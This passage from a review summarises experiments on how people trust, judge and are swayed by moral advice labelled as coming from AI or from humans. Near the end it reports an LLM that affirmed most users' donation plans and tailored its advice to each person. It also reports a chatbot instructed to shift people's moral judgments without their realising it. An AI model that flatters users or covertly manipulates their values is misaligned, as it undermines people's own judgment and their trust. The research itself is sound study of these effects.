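Only the first relationship experiment had an unlabeled group, and satisfaction in that group was closer to the human-label group than to the AI-label group. The AI label seems to have lowered satisfaction more than the human label raised it, but the differences were not significant, and readers without a label probably assumed a human author because the texts were chosen to sound human.

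Zhang and Gosline found the opposite pattern in a study of 1,203 people. ChatGPT-4 and ten professional writers from a large consulting firm wrote advertisements for products such as an air fryer and messages for campaigns such as recycling or stopping racism. Each participant saw texts from only one kind of author, so nobody could give the AI a lower score just to contrast it with a human. When the texts had no author labels, participants were more satisfied with ChatGPT-4's (5.29 out of 7) than with the professional writers' (4.93).

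Telling participants that a human expert had written a text raised their satisfaction by 0.09 points and the amount they would pay to use it by about 20%. Telling them that ChatGPT-4 had written it lowered satisfaction by 0.05 points, a drop that could easily be due to chance, and barely changed the amount they would pay. Telling them that an expert had started from a ChatGPT-4 draft produced no significant increase. Participants seem to have rewarded texts for being entirely human work, not just for involving a professional.

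The measure closest to moral argument was an exception. Participants rated how far each campaign message had convinced them to do what it asked. The AI label lowered this rating from 5.07 to 4.88, while the human label raised the rating of the experts' messages by about 0.10, so the AI label lowered ratings at least as much as the human label raised them. Zhang and Gosline give this result little weight because the difference disappeared when they compared the labeled group with people who knew only that some of the texts might be by AI. But that comparison may hide an effect of the AI label if people who suspected AI had already become harder to convince.

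Some readers say they think less of a text after learning that AI helped write it. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship (2025)*, people learned about AI's part in a text after reading it, and then explained how their view of it had changed. One had thought a persuasive text well written, but said that learning about the AI, which had contributed only 20% of it, "made it feel like it lacked a soul". This reader thought well of the text before learning about the AI, so dislike of the text can't have caused the belief that AI helped write it. However, people may exaggerate such changes when a researcher has just told them something that seems meant to change their minds.

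Garcia and colleagues suggest that people favour humans over machines as they favour members of their own group over outsiders. *The human-authorship halo (2025)* complicates this explanation. It tested judgments of literary style with true labels, swapped labels and no labels, and found that both human and AI judges favoured writing labelled as human. An AI model has no obvious reason to treat humans as its own group. It may have absorbed the preference from human writing or learned, as many readers have, to associate human authorship with quality.

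## Trust in human and AI advisors who give identical moral advice

Myers and Everett asked people whether they would trust an advisor with another moral problem, using dilemmas in which human and AI advisors gave the same recommendation for the same reason. They ran four experiments with 2,604 people in total in the United Kingdom and registered their main hypotheses in advance. Garcia and colleagues asked whether readers agreed with a text, and Festor and colleagues asked whether it was satisfying and empathic, but neither team asked about this kind of trust.

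### Two arguments in four dilemmas

In the first experiment, 1,008 people each read two dilemmas. One was a side-effect case, either Helen's hospital or a damaged submarine where sending oxygen to a group of injured people means taking it from one unconscious person. The other was a means case, either the crying baby or a choice of whether to crash into one motorcyclist to prevent a pile-up that would kill many more.

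Participants first marked on a seven-point scale what the person in the story should do. They then read an advisor's recommendation. Some advisors recommended the sacrifice and appealed to the greater good. Others rejected it, saying that "killing people is just wrong" and that the duty not to kill applies even when killing has good consequences. Each participant saw one advisor of each kind, with different names. Both advisors were human or both were AI, so no participant directly compared a human advisor with an AI one.

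After each recommendation, participants rated how trustworthy the advisor was, how willing they would be to trust the advisor on other issues, and how much they would blame someone who followed the advice. They also said whether they expected the advisor to share their view on a different moral problem.

### The size of the trust gap

Participants trusted the AI advisors less than the human ones, were less willing to rely on them in future, and put more blame on people who followed their advice. Myers and Everett present the average ratings in graphs, but their test statistics allow an estimate of the gaps. For two groups of about equal size, the gap in standard deviations is roughly 2√(F/N), where F is the test statistic and N is the number of people. For trust in the first experiment, F is 41.75 and N is 1,008, which gives 0.41. The second experiment, which had 1,030 participants and partly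 different dilemmas, gives almost the same results:

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the advisor | AI lower by 0.41 | AI lower by 0.44 |
| Willingness to trust the advisor on other issues | AI lower by 0.50 | AI lower by 0.50 |
| Blame for following the advice | AI higher by 0.24 | AI higher by 0.21 |

The AI label lowered trust by about half a point and raised blame by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, assuming that people's average ratings had a standard deviation of between 1 and 1.5 points, as they usually do on such scales. (The coefficient of 0.12 printed next to the first trust result is not the average gap. It seems to be the gap for one combination of dilemma and advice.) A randomly chosen person with the human advisor would report more trust than a randomly chosen person with the AI advisor only about 61% of the time. Trust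 ratings for the AI also tended to be above the midpoint of the scale, so participants did not reject it.

In Myers and Everett's first experiment, the trust gap was about twice as large in the side-effect cases as in the means cases (0.46 against 0.23 standard deviations, after adjusting for agreement with the advice). Similarly, the students in a study by Zhang, Wu and colleagues were harsher on an AI in the trolley case but not in the footbridge case. But when Myers and Everett reused the same two means cases in their second experiment, the gap was 0.42, so the smaller gap in the first experiment may have been due to chance.

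### Different credentials for the same advice

The human and AI advisors gave identical advice, but Myers and Everett described them differently. Before the recommendation, participants read that the human had drawn on "knowledge about the ethics and similar cases", while the AI had drawn on "advancements in machine learning about moral cases". As far as participants knew, the human had studied ethics and the AI was a new piece of technology. Someone with no prejudice against machines could reasonably prefer the human, who seemed to know the subject.

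It is unclear how much of the half-point gap this explains. An experimenter could test it by telling both groups that the advisor had learned from the same ethics books and past cases. The study also had no group with an unlabeled advisor, so the gap could reflect a penalty for the AI, a bonus for the human expert, or both. When Meincke and colleagues revealed the source of each piece of advice, Appiah's ratings rose more than GPT-4's fell, so a bonus for expertise is plausible.

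The AI was also fictional. Myers and Everett avoided the look of ChatGPT so that participants would not think too much about tools not designed to give ethical advice. People who already take personal problems to a chatbot may trust it more than they trust a system they have just read about.

### Agreeing with a machine

People trust advisors who agree with them. If participants had agreed less often with the AI advisors, that alone could have lowered trust. Myers and Everett therefore used each participant's own answer to score agreement from −3 to 3. For example, two participants who are certain that Helen should redirect the gas, and who read advice telling her to do so, each score 3. The analysis then tests whether the one with the AI advisor still reports less trust.

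Agreement with the advice was the strongest predictor of trust in every analysis, but the gap in trust between human and AI advisors remained in both experiments. However, the agreement score covers only the recommendation. A participant could agree that Helen should redirect the gas and still think "the greater good" is a poor reason to do it.

The more participants agreed with a human advisor, the more they expected to agree with that person about a different moral problem. Agreement with an AI did not have the same effect, and Myers and Everett report that it even lowered this expectation. They conclude that people are more likely to treat good advice as a fluke when it comes from an AI. The difference between human and AI advisors was small in the first experiment (p = 0.031) and clearer in the second (p < 0.001).

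These expectations were linked to trust, which was highest when participants agreed with the advice and also expected to agree with the advisor in future. This link doesn't show that expecting disagreement causes distrust. Participants were asked about future agreement last, after rating the advisor's trustworthiness, so some may have predicted disagreement because they already distrusted the AI.

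If people do treat an AI's good advice as a fluke, it will be hard for an AI to earn trust by giving advice people like. Unlike a forecasting model, an AI moral advisor seldom has a record of accuracy that could earn trust instead.

### Harming one person and helping strangers

Under utilitarianism, people should sacrifice one person to save several and give strangers' interests the same weight as those of family and friends. Psychologists call the first demand instrumental harm and the second impartial beneficence. Ordinary people who accept one often don't accept the other.

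The second experiment compared advice about instrumental harm with advice about impartial beneficence. For instrumental harm, Myers and Everett reused the crying baby and motorcyclist dilemmas. For impartial beneficence, they used stories about helping strangers or people closer to home. In one, Janet has planned to spend a week building houses for charity when her mother, stuck at home after an operation, becomes lonely. In another, Simon can give his savings to a malaria charity or help buy a guide dog for a child at his son's school. The utilitarian advisor told Janet to build the houses because this would make more people happier. The other advisor cited her special duty to those close to her.

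About 45% of participants favoured the utilitarian choice in the harm dilemmas, compared with 22% in the helping dilemmas. Participants trusted the utilitarian advisor less in both. After the adjustment for agreement, this difference in trust disappeared in the helping dilemmas, so participants seem to have trusted that advisor less there mainly because they disagreed with the advice. Some of the difference remained in the harm dilemmas.

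Research on people has found the same pattern. Everett and colleagues found in 2016 that people trust someone who refuses to push the man off the footbridge more than someone who would push him, even in games with money. One explanation is that someone who will not sacrifice a stranger for the greater good is a safer friend. Political leaders, however, gain trust when they favour helping people impartially, because that is part of their job. Myers and Everett found that an impartial AI advisor did not gain trust in this way, though they had thought it might.

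In the dilemmas about harm, agreeing with the advisor raised people's trust more for utilitarian advisors than for non-utilitarian ones. This suggests that people are fairly tolerant of an advisor who refuses to kill when they would have chosen the sacrifice, but much less tolerant of one who recommends killing when they would have refused.

### Whether utilitarian advice costs an AI more

Participants in these experiments trusted AI advisors less than human ones, and they generally trusted utilitarian advisors less than non-utilitarian ones. The experiments did not show that utilitarian advice reduced trust in an AI more than trust in a human, since the relevant interaction was not significant for trust in either one (p = 0.059 and p = 0.129). Readers could conclude otherwise from the University of Kent's headline announcing the results, which said that people are wary of AI moral advice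 "especially when it's utilitarian".

In the harm dilemmas of the second experiment, recommending the sacrifice reduced trust in the human advisor significantly more than trust in the AI, after adjustment for participants' agreement with the advice (p = 0.019). The published coefficients appear to imply a drop of about 0.34 standard deviations for the human and 0.11 for the AI, among people who neither agreed nor disagreed with the advice. The same dilemmas showed no significant difference in the first experiment, so this result needs to be replicated. Myers and Everett suggest that an AI could usefully raise options that a person would be reluctant to mention for fear of seeming callous.

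People may penalise the AI less for utilitarian advice because they expect it from an AI. In the second experiment, participants rated utilitarian advice as less surprising from an AI than from a human, and non-utilitarian advice as more surprising. They generally placed less trust in advisors who surprised them.

### Predictable advisors and erratic ones

Two smaller experiments tested these expectations without labels. In the first experiment, 189 people saw how three advisors answered three versions of the crying baby case. In the second version, the father would use a pillow instead of his hand, which should make no moral difference. In the third version, the death would save 100 people instead of five, which arguably should make a moral difference.

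Participants most trusted an advisor who always refused, and also thought this advisor the most likely to be human. They gave the lowest ratings on both questions to one who changed position for the pillow but not for the 100 people. The researchers had predicted that the highest ratings would go to an advisor who changed position only for the 100 people. Most participants thought it wrong to kill the baby even to save 100 people, so the advisor whom the researchers considered sensitive may have seemed wrong to them. No advisor always recommended the sacrifice, so participants could have liked either consistency or refusal.

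The last experiment, with 377 people, dealt with both problems. A masked man has planted a bomb in an office and will call off the explosion only if James kills a colleague at random. Four advisors answered three versions of the case:

| Advisor | James can save 5 | Julie can save 5 | James can save 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always recommends killing | Kill | Kill | Kill |
| Never recommends killing | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
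| Responds to the numbers | Refuse | Refuse | Kill |
| Responds to the name | Refuse | Kill | Refuse |

After rating the advisors, participants learned that at least one was based on AI and picked the one most likely to be an AI and the one most likely to be human. Almost half (48.5%) chose the advisor who always recommended killing as the most likely AI, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The most common choice for the human was the advisor who always refused (38.2%). People therefore seem to expect an AI to be rigidly utilitarian rather than erratic.

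Participants still trusted the erratic advisor, who changed position when James became Julie, the least, although they agreed least with the one who always recommended killing. Myers and Everett also conclude that people trust consistent advisors more than those who change their minds for good reasons, but their results support this only for the advisor who always refused. Trust in the advisor who always recommended killing did not differ significantly from trust in the one whose advice depended on the numbers.

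This last experiment suggests another explanation for the fluke finding. The question about future agreement concerned "a different kind of moral problem". Someone who thinks an AI always counts lives could agree with it about Helen and still expect to disagree about a broken promise or a neglected friend. That person would attribute the good advice to a fixed method that happened to give the right answer this time, rather than to luck.

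Predicting that an AI will decide by the number of lives saved is also different from thinking that it should. In the coal-mine studies, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues concluded that people hold humans and robots to broadly similar norms. People could apply the same moral standard to both and still expect the machine not to meet it.

### Expecting smarter machines to be more moral

The advice experiments did not specify how capable the AI was. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) later reported nine experiments with nearly 4,000 people, which found that people expect a more intelligent AI to be more moral.

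One experiment had 362 participants read about either a man called Tom or a system called OmegaAI. At first, the man or the AI had very low intelligence, which the researchers defined as the ability to achieve whatever goals one has. A medical or technical breakthrough then raised it to a superhuman level. Participants rated moral competence (knowing moral norms, foreseeing good and bad outcomes, and justifying actions) separately from moral motivation (wanting to avoid harm, help others and be fair). The published coefficients imply these average changes on the seven-point scales:

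| Rating | Tom | OmegaAI |
|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | +2.41 | +2.51 |
| Moral motivation | +0.84 | +1.75 |
| Trustworthiness | +0.19 | +2.04 |
| Danger | +0.54 | −0.38 |

OmegaAI started 1.8 points behind Tom on trust, and the breakthrough closed that gap. In an experiment where each participant read about only one level of intelligence, people also trusted a highly intelligent AI about as much as a human. The lower trust in AI moral advisors may therefore depend partly on how capable people imagine the AI to be. But in a pilot experiment described in the supplement to *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, even participants who read about a highly intelligent AI did not expect it to be more moral than a human.

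The fall in danger was small, and the evidence for it was weak. In another experiment, the researchers asked people directly how such a breakthrough would change either the man or the AI. The 187 people who answered about the AI expected it to become both more trustworthy and more dangerous.

Moral competence plausibly rises with intelligence, since a more capable system can learn more about what people consider wrong, but it is less clear that moral motivation does. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong have defended the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goals, including harmful ones. Myers and Everett accept that more capable models currently tend to match human moral judgments better, but attribute this mostly to deliberate safety training. If so, people who infer good motives from intelligence alone could be badly wrong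 about a capable model without such training.

### A chatbot's tone

How an AI talks also affects the moral qualities people see in it, though not simply by making it seem kind. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao had 447 people in China chat with an AI about stress for about six minutes. The chatbot was warm and used emojis with some participants, and was formal and efficient with others. It then gave either utilitarian or rule-based advice on a dilemma that was life-or-death for some participants and less serious for others.

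Tone alone had little effect on whether people thought the chatbot could make moral choices or feel moral concern. When the stakes were low, people tended to see more moral emotion in the warm chatbot and to trust it more. When lives were at stake, they saw more moral emotion and more capacity for moral choice in the formal chatbot, especially when it gave utilitarian advice.

Participants also saw slightly more moral emotion in a chatbot that accepted harm to one person to save more people than in one that refused. Zhang suggests that participants took the advice as concern for the people it would save. British participants seem to have imagined something colder and more calculating, but the two studies measured different things in different countries. Zhang and Zhao also didn't test a human advisor, so people may want the same change of tone from a doctor or a priest.

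### Religious belief and moral authority

Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026) ran two surveys with a total of 695 American adults for *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*. People who prayed and attended services more often also reported asking chatbots for moral advice more often (r = 0.31 and 0.33). One might have expected religious people to be reluctant to do this, since the Vatican has warned against putting artifacts in the place of God. Religious practice accounted for about a tenth of the variation in how often people asked, and the link remained after adjustment for age, education, income, social status and politics.

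The link seems to exist mostly because religious people ask for more moral advice in general. How often people consulted 13 other sources, none of them religious or AI, accounted for about 70% of the link in the first survey and 45% in the second. Seeing chatbots as trusted moral authorities accounted for about a fifth in each. The evidence on authority is weaker because religious people in the second survey were not significantly more likely to see chatbots this way after adjustment for age, politics and the other characteristics. Both surveys measured everything at one time, so they can't show that religion causes any of these differences.

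Zheng and colleagues also considered whether belief in objective moral truth might make people care less about who delivers it, since a machine could report a moral fact as well as a priest could. Religious participants believed more strongly in objective morality, but among people with similar levels of religious practice, those who held this belief did not ask chatbots for moral advice significantly more often.

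## How far AI moral advice changes people's minds

People trust AI moral advisors less than human ones, but they may still follow the advice. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl tested this three weeks after ChatGPT's release (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023).

### ChatGPT on the trolley and the footbridge

The researchers asked ChatGPT, in several wordings, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It argued for the sacrifice in some conversations and against it in others. The researchers kept three answers of each kind and showed one to each of 1,851 US residents, together with either the trolley or the footbridge dilemma. Some participants read that the answer came from ChatGPT, "an AI-powered chatbot, which uses deep learning to talk like a human". Others saw the same answers attributed to a moral advisor, with no mention of ChatGPT.

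The advice shifted judgments in both dilemmas and under both labels. In the footbridge case it even reversed the majority view. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), a later preprint by the same team, gives the share of people who thought it right to push the man:

| Label | Advice to push | Advice not to push |
|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor | 72% | 17% |
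| ChatGPT | 63% | 25% |

The gap is 55 points for the moral advisor and 38 for ChatGPT. Krügel and colleagues call the two effects almost the same, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054), so people may have given ChatGPT's advice somewhat less weight. There was no sign of this in the trolley case (p = 0.622).

Afterwards, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. That figure alone doesn't show that they were wrong, because a 38-point gap could arise if the advice changed only 19% of answers, averaged over the two groups. About 80% of people would then have been unaffected.

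The judgments participants thought they would have made without advice still differed according to the advice they had read. This is better evidence that they underestimated its influence, because these judgments would have been much the same if participants could recognise that influence. For people advised by ChatGPT, the difference was no smaller than in their actual judgments. Participants did recognise some of the moral advisor's influence in the footbridge case. They were less confident that other participants would have judged the same without advice. Only 67% thought so, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the others.

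### Dropped participants and a missing comparison

Krügel and colleagues analysed only 767 of their 1,851 participants, because the rest could not correctly say who had advised them and what the advice was. They had planned this exclusion, but it may have made the advice look more influential than it was. Suppose someone skims the advice, thinks it wrong to push the man, and later guesses that the advice was against pushing. This person stays in the sample if the guess is right but is excluded if the advice was to push. The people left in each group would then agree with their advice more often than the full group did, even if nobody had changed their mind.

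The experiment also had no group without advice, so it could not show whether people moved toward the sacrifice, away from it or both. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, included such a group in Japan. Among 111 people who received no advice, 50.5% thought it right to divert the trolley and 22.5% thought it right to push the man. Another 1,814 people each read advice on one of four problems, including the trolley and footbridge cases. GPT-4 wrote all the advice, but half the participants were told it came from an expert.

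Under either label, advice moved judgments of the trolley case in both directions but had no significant effect in the footbridge case. Ikeda suggests that logical advice may not overcome the horror of pushing someone, and that Japanese people may be especially resistant to it. A simpler possible explanation is that Ikeda's analysis included people who had not taken in the advice. Either way, the trolley result has held up better than the reversal in the footbridge case.

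Ikeda also found that people who worry about making wrong decisions were more likely to say that the advice had changed their answer, but trust in AI made no significant difference. This finding depends on people knowing what they would have answered without advice, and the American participants were bad at judging that.

ChatGPT's answers in 2022 contradicted each other, so their effects across many users would have partly cancelled out. According to *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, its advice on these two dilemmas later became more utilitarian from one version to the next. Advice that consistently leans one way could move many people in the same direction.

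### The laptop under two labels

Landes and colleagues studied advice on everyday conflicts between self-interest and the interests of others, because few people will ever ask a chatbot whether to push a man off a bridge. One dilemma was whether to sell a laptop to a stranger for $300 after promising it to an uncle for $200. In their first experiment, 189 people in the UK read advice on six such dilemmas. Some participants read only selfish advice and others only altruistic advice. GPT-4o wrote all of it, but half the participants thought the philosopher Frederick Shields had.

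The selfish advice on the laptop was that the stranger's offer is "a fair market opportunity" and the uncle will probably understand. The altruistic advice was that keeping the promise builds trust and will bring more joy than the extra money. On a slider from −50 (selfish) to 50 (altruistic), answers differed between the two kinds of advice by about 13 points under one label and 15 points under the other. The difference between the labels could easily be due to chance.

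The label had no detectable effect on how participants rated the advice's quality either, and they rated the human advisor only slightly more reliable than the AI (57.6 against 51.1 out of 100). Quality ratings did depend on what the advice recommended, averaging 78.9 for the altruistic advice and 39.2 for the selfish advice.

A sample of 189 people is too small to show that the two labels are equally persuasive. The published statistics imply that the true difference between them could plausibly be as large as 13 points in one direction or 9 in the other. The advice itself made a difference of only about 14 points, so one label could still be much more persuasive than the other.

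Larger studies make a big difference in persuasion between AI and human advisors less likely. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) studied 6,896 people in 12 countries, who trusted human advisors more than AI but still tended to move their judgments toward the AI's advice. In a University of Regensburg dissertation, *What Should (A)I Do?*, Wolff (2026) ran four studies of sacrificial and everyday dilemmas and found no meaningful difference in persuasion in any of them. In one, participants saw advice from an AI and a human side by side. When the two disagreed, people went by what the advice said and how helpful it seemed, and showed no general preference for either advisor.

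These studies conflict with the footbridge result on which advice is persuasive. Wolff found that advice against the sacrifice reliably swayed people, while advice for it had very little effect. In the 12-country study, people also moved more toward AI advice when it was based on duties. If these findings are right, an AI would have more trouble talking people into a sacrifice than out of one.

### An advisor that has just talked nonsense

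A label gives people little information about how good an advisor is. In their second experiment, Landes and colleagues let 490 people try out an advisor themselves. Participants first gave their own view of the laptop dilemma or a similar one about a used car. They then tested "AdviceAI" by asking it two questions of their own and reading its advice on a third problem. AdviceAI was GPT-4o with instructions to be either very useful or useless. When one participant asked the useless version how to handle a group project if teammates don't do their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants.

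Participants noticed. After their own two questions, they rated the quality of the useless version at −33.4 and the useful version at 38.0, on a scale from −50 to 50. Everyone then saw the original dilemma again, with the same sensible advice from the first experiment, and answered a second time. The published coefficients imply these average changes, where positive numbers are moves toward the altruistic option:

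| Earlier answers from AdviceAI | After altruistic advice | After selfish advice |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | +6.2 | −17.6 |
| Useless | +11.5 | −17.6 |

The useless advisor was at least as persuasive as the useful one. The gap between the two kinds of advice was 29 points with the useless advisor and 24 with the useful one. This null result is more informative than the one for labels, because the margin of error makes it unlikely that the useless advisor's earlier nonsense reduced the gap by more than about 5 points.

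Participants may have thought AdviceAI had improved, because the researchers had told them their ratings would help fine-tune it and its last piece of advice made sense. By the end, their average rating of the useless version had risen from −33.4 to 0.6. They still rated it well below the useful version and said they would be less willing to follow its advice, although they had just followed it to the same extent.

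The selfish advice also changed answers more than the altruistic advice did, although people thought worse of an advisor who gave it. This could be partly because answers had more room on the slider to move toward the selfish end. In a later experiment with the same dilemmas, participants started at about 25 on the altruistic side, which left about 25 points to move in the altruistic direction and 75 in the selfish direction.

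### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

In the second experiment, people judged the last piece of advice separately from the advisor's record. To find out whether the reasons in that advice had persuaded people or they had merely deferred to the advisor, Landes and colleagues ran a third experiment with 663 participants. This time AdviceAI was always useful in the practice questions and always recommended the selfish option, and only the reasons it gave varied.

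One group read the original argument about the fair market opportunity. A second read a recommendation to sell the laptop for more money, followed by a neutral restatement of the situation to make the text equally long. A third read absurd reasons: that "laptops are known to become sentient" and might feel underappreciated at $200, and that mythical squirrels predict that selling for more will make you a legend.

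People who read the bare recommendation moved 6.9 points toward the selfish option, while those who read the absurd reasons moved 6.9 points toward keeping the promise. The good reasons were not significantly more persuasive than no reasons.

Good reasons did not significantly increase the effect of the recommendation, but the estimate is imprecise. Landes and colleagues report that the groups given good reasons and no reasons moved 8.4 points on average, which means that the group given good reasons moved about 10. Good reasons may therefore have added about 3 points, though the published test statistics suggest the true addition could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to 7. The experiment shows that a recommendation can be persuasive without reasons, but it does not rule out that good reasons would double its effect.

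None of these shifts was large. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) cites earlier research in which people moved 20% to 30% of the way toward other people's advice. If we treat the selfish end of the slider as the advice, people in the third experiment moved about 9% of the way after the recommendation alone and 13% after the good reasons.

Participants' reports did not match their behavior. They were more likely to say that the advice had made them rethink when it contained good reasons. They also tended to deny that a recommendation from AdviceAI was itself a reason to change their answer, though a recommendation without reasons had just changed many of their answers.

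*Justification optional* (2026), from the same team as the 2023 trolley experiment, reported a similar result. The study gave 1,269 people advice on a trolley dilemma, with or without an ethical justification, and attributed it to either ChatGPT or a human. People accepted advice without a justification as readily as advice with one, even when they thought the advisor was human, so the effect doesn't seem to be specific to AI.

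### Why a recommendation might be enough

Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to an AI's moral advice when it "seems good enough". On this account, readers check the advice for obvious defects and, if they find none, move toward the recommendation because the AI made it. Landes and colleagues compare this to the way people use AI-written code or routine emails after a quick check. The account explains why AdviceAI's earlier nonsense didn't matter, since people check each piece of advice separately, and why recommendations backed by absurd reasons failed to persuade. Wolff similarly describes advice as a shortcut that saves people the effort of thinking a dilemma through.

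But people may also respond to a recommendation by finding their own reasons. The text without reasons restated both prices, so readers could still see the main argument for selling to the stranger. Someone who reads the recommendation and thinks "$100 is a lot of money, and my uncle would get over it" has changed their mind because of a reason, even though the AI didn't supply it. The good reasons would then add little, because most people can think of them without help.

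This explanation fits the second experiment fairly well. Readers had little reason to defer to an advisor that had just recommended interpretive dance, but a suggestion from anyone to sell the laptop for more could naturally lead them to reconsider. The effect of the absurd reasons is harder to explain this way. The text with those reasons contained the same recommendation and prices, so readers could have found their own reasons there too, but they moved in the opposite direction. Perhaps the squirrels distracted them from the money or made the selfish option look ridiculous. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this reversal and advise caution about it.

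An experimenter could test the two explanations by telling some participants that the AI chose its recommendation at random. People who defer to the AI would then have no reason to change their minds, while people who use the recommendation as a prompt to look for reasons still might. Asking participants to list their reasons before and after the advice would also help distinguish the two explanations.

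*Justification optional* proposes another explanation, that advice gives people an easy way out of a dilemma. Someone torn between two bad options can follow the advice, and the reasons behind it hardly matter. This is plausible for a trolley case, where neither option feels right, but less so for the laptop case, where the average participant clearly favored keeping the promise at first. There, the advice may instead have made people feel free to choose what they secretly wanted. That can't be the whole explanation, because altruistic advice swayed people too.

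Some of the change may also come from the experiment itself. People who answer a question, read advice and then see the same question again may assume the researchers expect them to reconsider. A follow-up a few weeks later, presented as a separate survey, would show whether they had really changed their minds.

### One AI against six people

Reasons made a clear difference in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026). The study adapted the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people often went along with a group that gave an obviously wrong answer. In Moscow, 165 people answered 18 moral dilemmas. A control group answered without any influence, and the others formed three groups of about 41. On 12 of the dilemmas, these three groups first heard an answer that the researchers had chosen because most Russians would reject it.

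In one group, each participant joined a video call with six people who worked for the researchers and gave the same scripted answers. The participant always spoke third from last. Another group heard the answers in a robotic voice that they believed was an AI. The last group heard the same kind of voice add a sentence or two of justification, such as an appeal to minimising harm.

The AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the six humans did, and both influenced people more than the AI that gave only answers. The direction of these differences is more reliable than their size. Venerina and colleagues measured conformity by how close participants' answers were to the control group's typical answers, but they also describe the scripted answers as the opposite of those typical answers. They call the scripted answers deontological, although some of the AI's quoted justifications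 are utilitarian.

This seems to contradict the laptop experiment, where a bare recommendation was enough. The results may differ because the option recommended there was easier to defend. People can easily see why someone would sell a laptop for more money, but when an AI gives a moral answer that most people find wrong and offers no reason, they may conclude that it has made a mistake. Some participants in this group thought the AI needed more training, and one called it "simply a soulless machine that mathematically calculates" whom to save. A short justification could remove that suspicion, as the "seems good enough" account would predict, or supply a reason that listeners could not find for themselves.

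Participants also wrote down each answer privately after saying it aloud. In the group with six humans, 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% in the group with the reasoning AI and 0.8% in the group with the bare AI. People evidently said things they didn't believe to please the other humans, and felt little need to do so for an AI. Venerina and colleagues infer that the AI's reasoning genuinely changed people's minds, which may be true, but they did not ask participants for their views before the AI spoke. They also compared six humans with one AI, so we cannot tell from the comparison how persuasive a single human giving the same reasons would have been.

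### Live conversations about real money

In all these experiments, the researchers decided in advance what the advisor would recommend. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) let the advisors choose what to recommend. Participants had a chance to win £97 and chose how much of it they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Before choosing, some discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant in the same way, and others had no discussion. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisors.

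People trusted the LLM more, rating it 5.64 out of 7 for trustworthiness and the human advisors 4.35, a difference of 0.92 standard deviations. They also found the LLM more rational and more convincing. Myers and Everett found the reverse with identical advice, but here the advice was very different. The LLM wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 64.5 for the humans, and was more likely to give facts about the charity and to justify its recommendation. The human advisors were also ordinary participants, without the expertise that Myers and Everett gave theirs.

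Only 64% of the people who chatted with a human believed they had. Maier and colleagues repeated the main analyses with these people alone, and the LLM's advantage in trust remained. Because the LLM and the humans wrote different things, the experiment cannot isolate the effect of knowing who the advisor is, but it shows that a preference for human advisors can disappear when the human makes little effort.

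The LLM's advantage in trust did not lead to larger donations. On average, people chose to give £25.80 after talking to the LLM, £28.30 after talking to a human and £30.40 without advice. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect. The results are consistent with the LLM lowering donations by as much as £10 compared with no advice.

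This result is consistent with the experiments in which advice changed people's judgments. Landes and colleagues gave everyone in a group advice in the same direction, so any influence would shift the group's average. In the live chats, one person might hear that £20 was generous and another that £60 would be better. Such advice could change individual decisions in both directions without changing the average.

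The advisors also rarely challenged what people already planned to do. In the chat transcripts, 87% of the LLM advisors and 47% of the human ones affirmed the person's plan. When advisors suggested an amount, the LLM's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' £35.90. But when Maier and colleagues put the decision directly to the same model, outside any conversation, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. It seems to have adapted its advice to the person it was talking to. The more people thought their advisor agreed with them, the less manipulative they found it, so people may readily trust an advisor that changes nobody's mind.

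A chatbot instructed to change people's minds can have a much larger effect. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios and then discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to make their judgments either stricter or more lenient. Their judgments moved in the intended direction by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, and the shifts were larger two weeks later. Conversations with a control chatbot did not change their judgments. Participants did not realise that the first chatbot was meant to persuade them, and they rated the two equally likable and convincing, so nobody could have told from these ratings which one had changed their judgments. The sample was small and there was no human persuader for comparison, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

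## Finding flawed arguments under human and AI labels

Most experiments on moral advice can't measure how well people tell good reasoning from bad, because they have no agreed standard for which reasoning is good. Landes and colleagues got around this by giving some participants absurd reasons, but all their participants thought the reasons came from an AI. Nahar and colleagues used comments containing recognised fallacies and varied who had supposedly written them.

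### The same comments under five labels

The participants were 505 adults in the United States. Each read 32 news headlines with a comment below each one, and rated the comment's reasoning from 1 (not at all logically accurate) to 5 (completely logically accurate). Half the comments contained one of eight kinds of fallacy: appeals to authority, majority opinion, nature, tradition and worse problems; false dilemmas; hasty generalizations; and slippery slopes. One comment, which the researchers counted as an appeal to tradition, argued that being scared of snakes has saved many Nepalese lives, so people should stick to the tradition if they want to stay alive.

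Every article had both a flawed and a sound comment, and each participant saw only one of them. Participants learned at the start that all the comments were by a human, by an AI, by a human with AI assistance or by an AI with human assistance, or they learned nothing about the source. In fact, people with AI assistance had written all of them. The average ratings were these:

| Label | Sound comments | Flawed comments | Difference |
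|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 |
| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 1.28 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 1.29 |
| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 0.42 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 0.49 |

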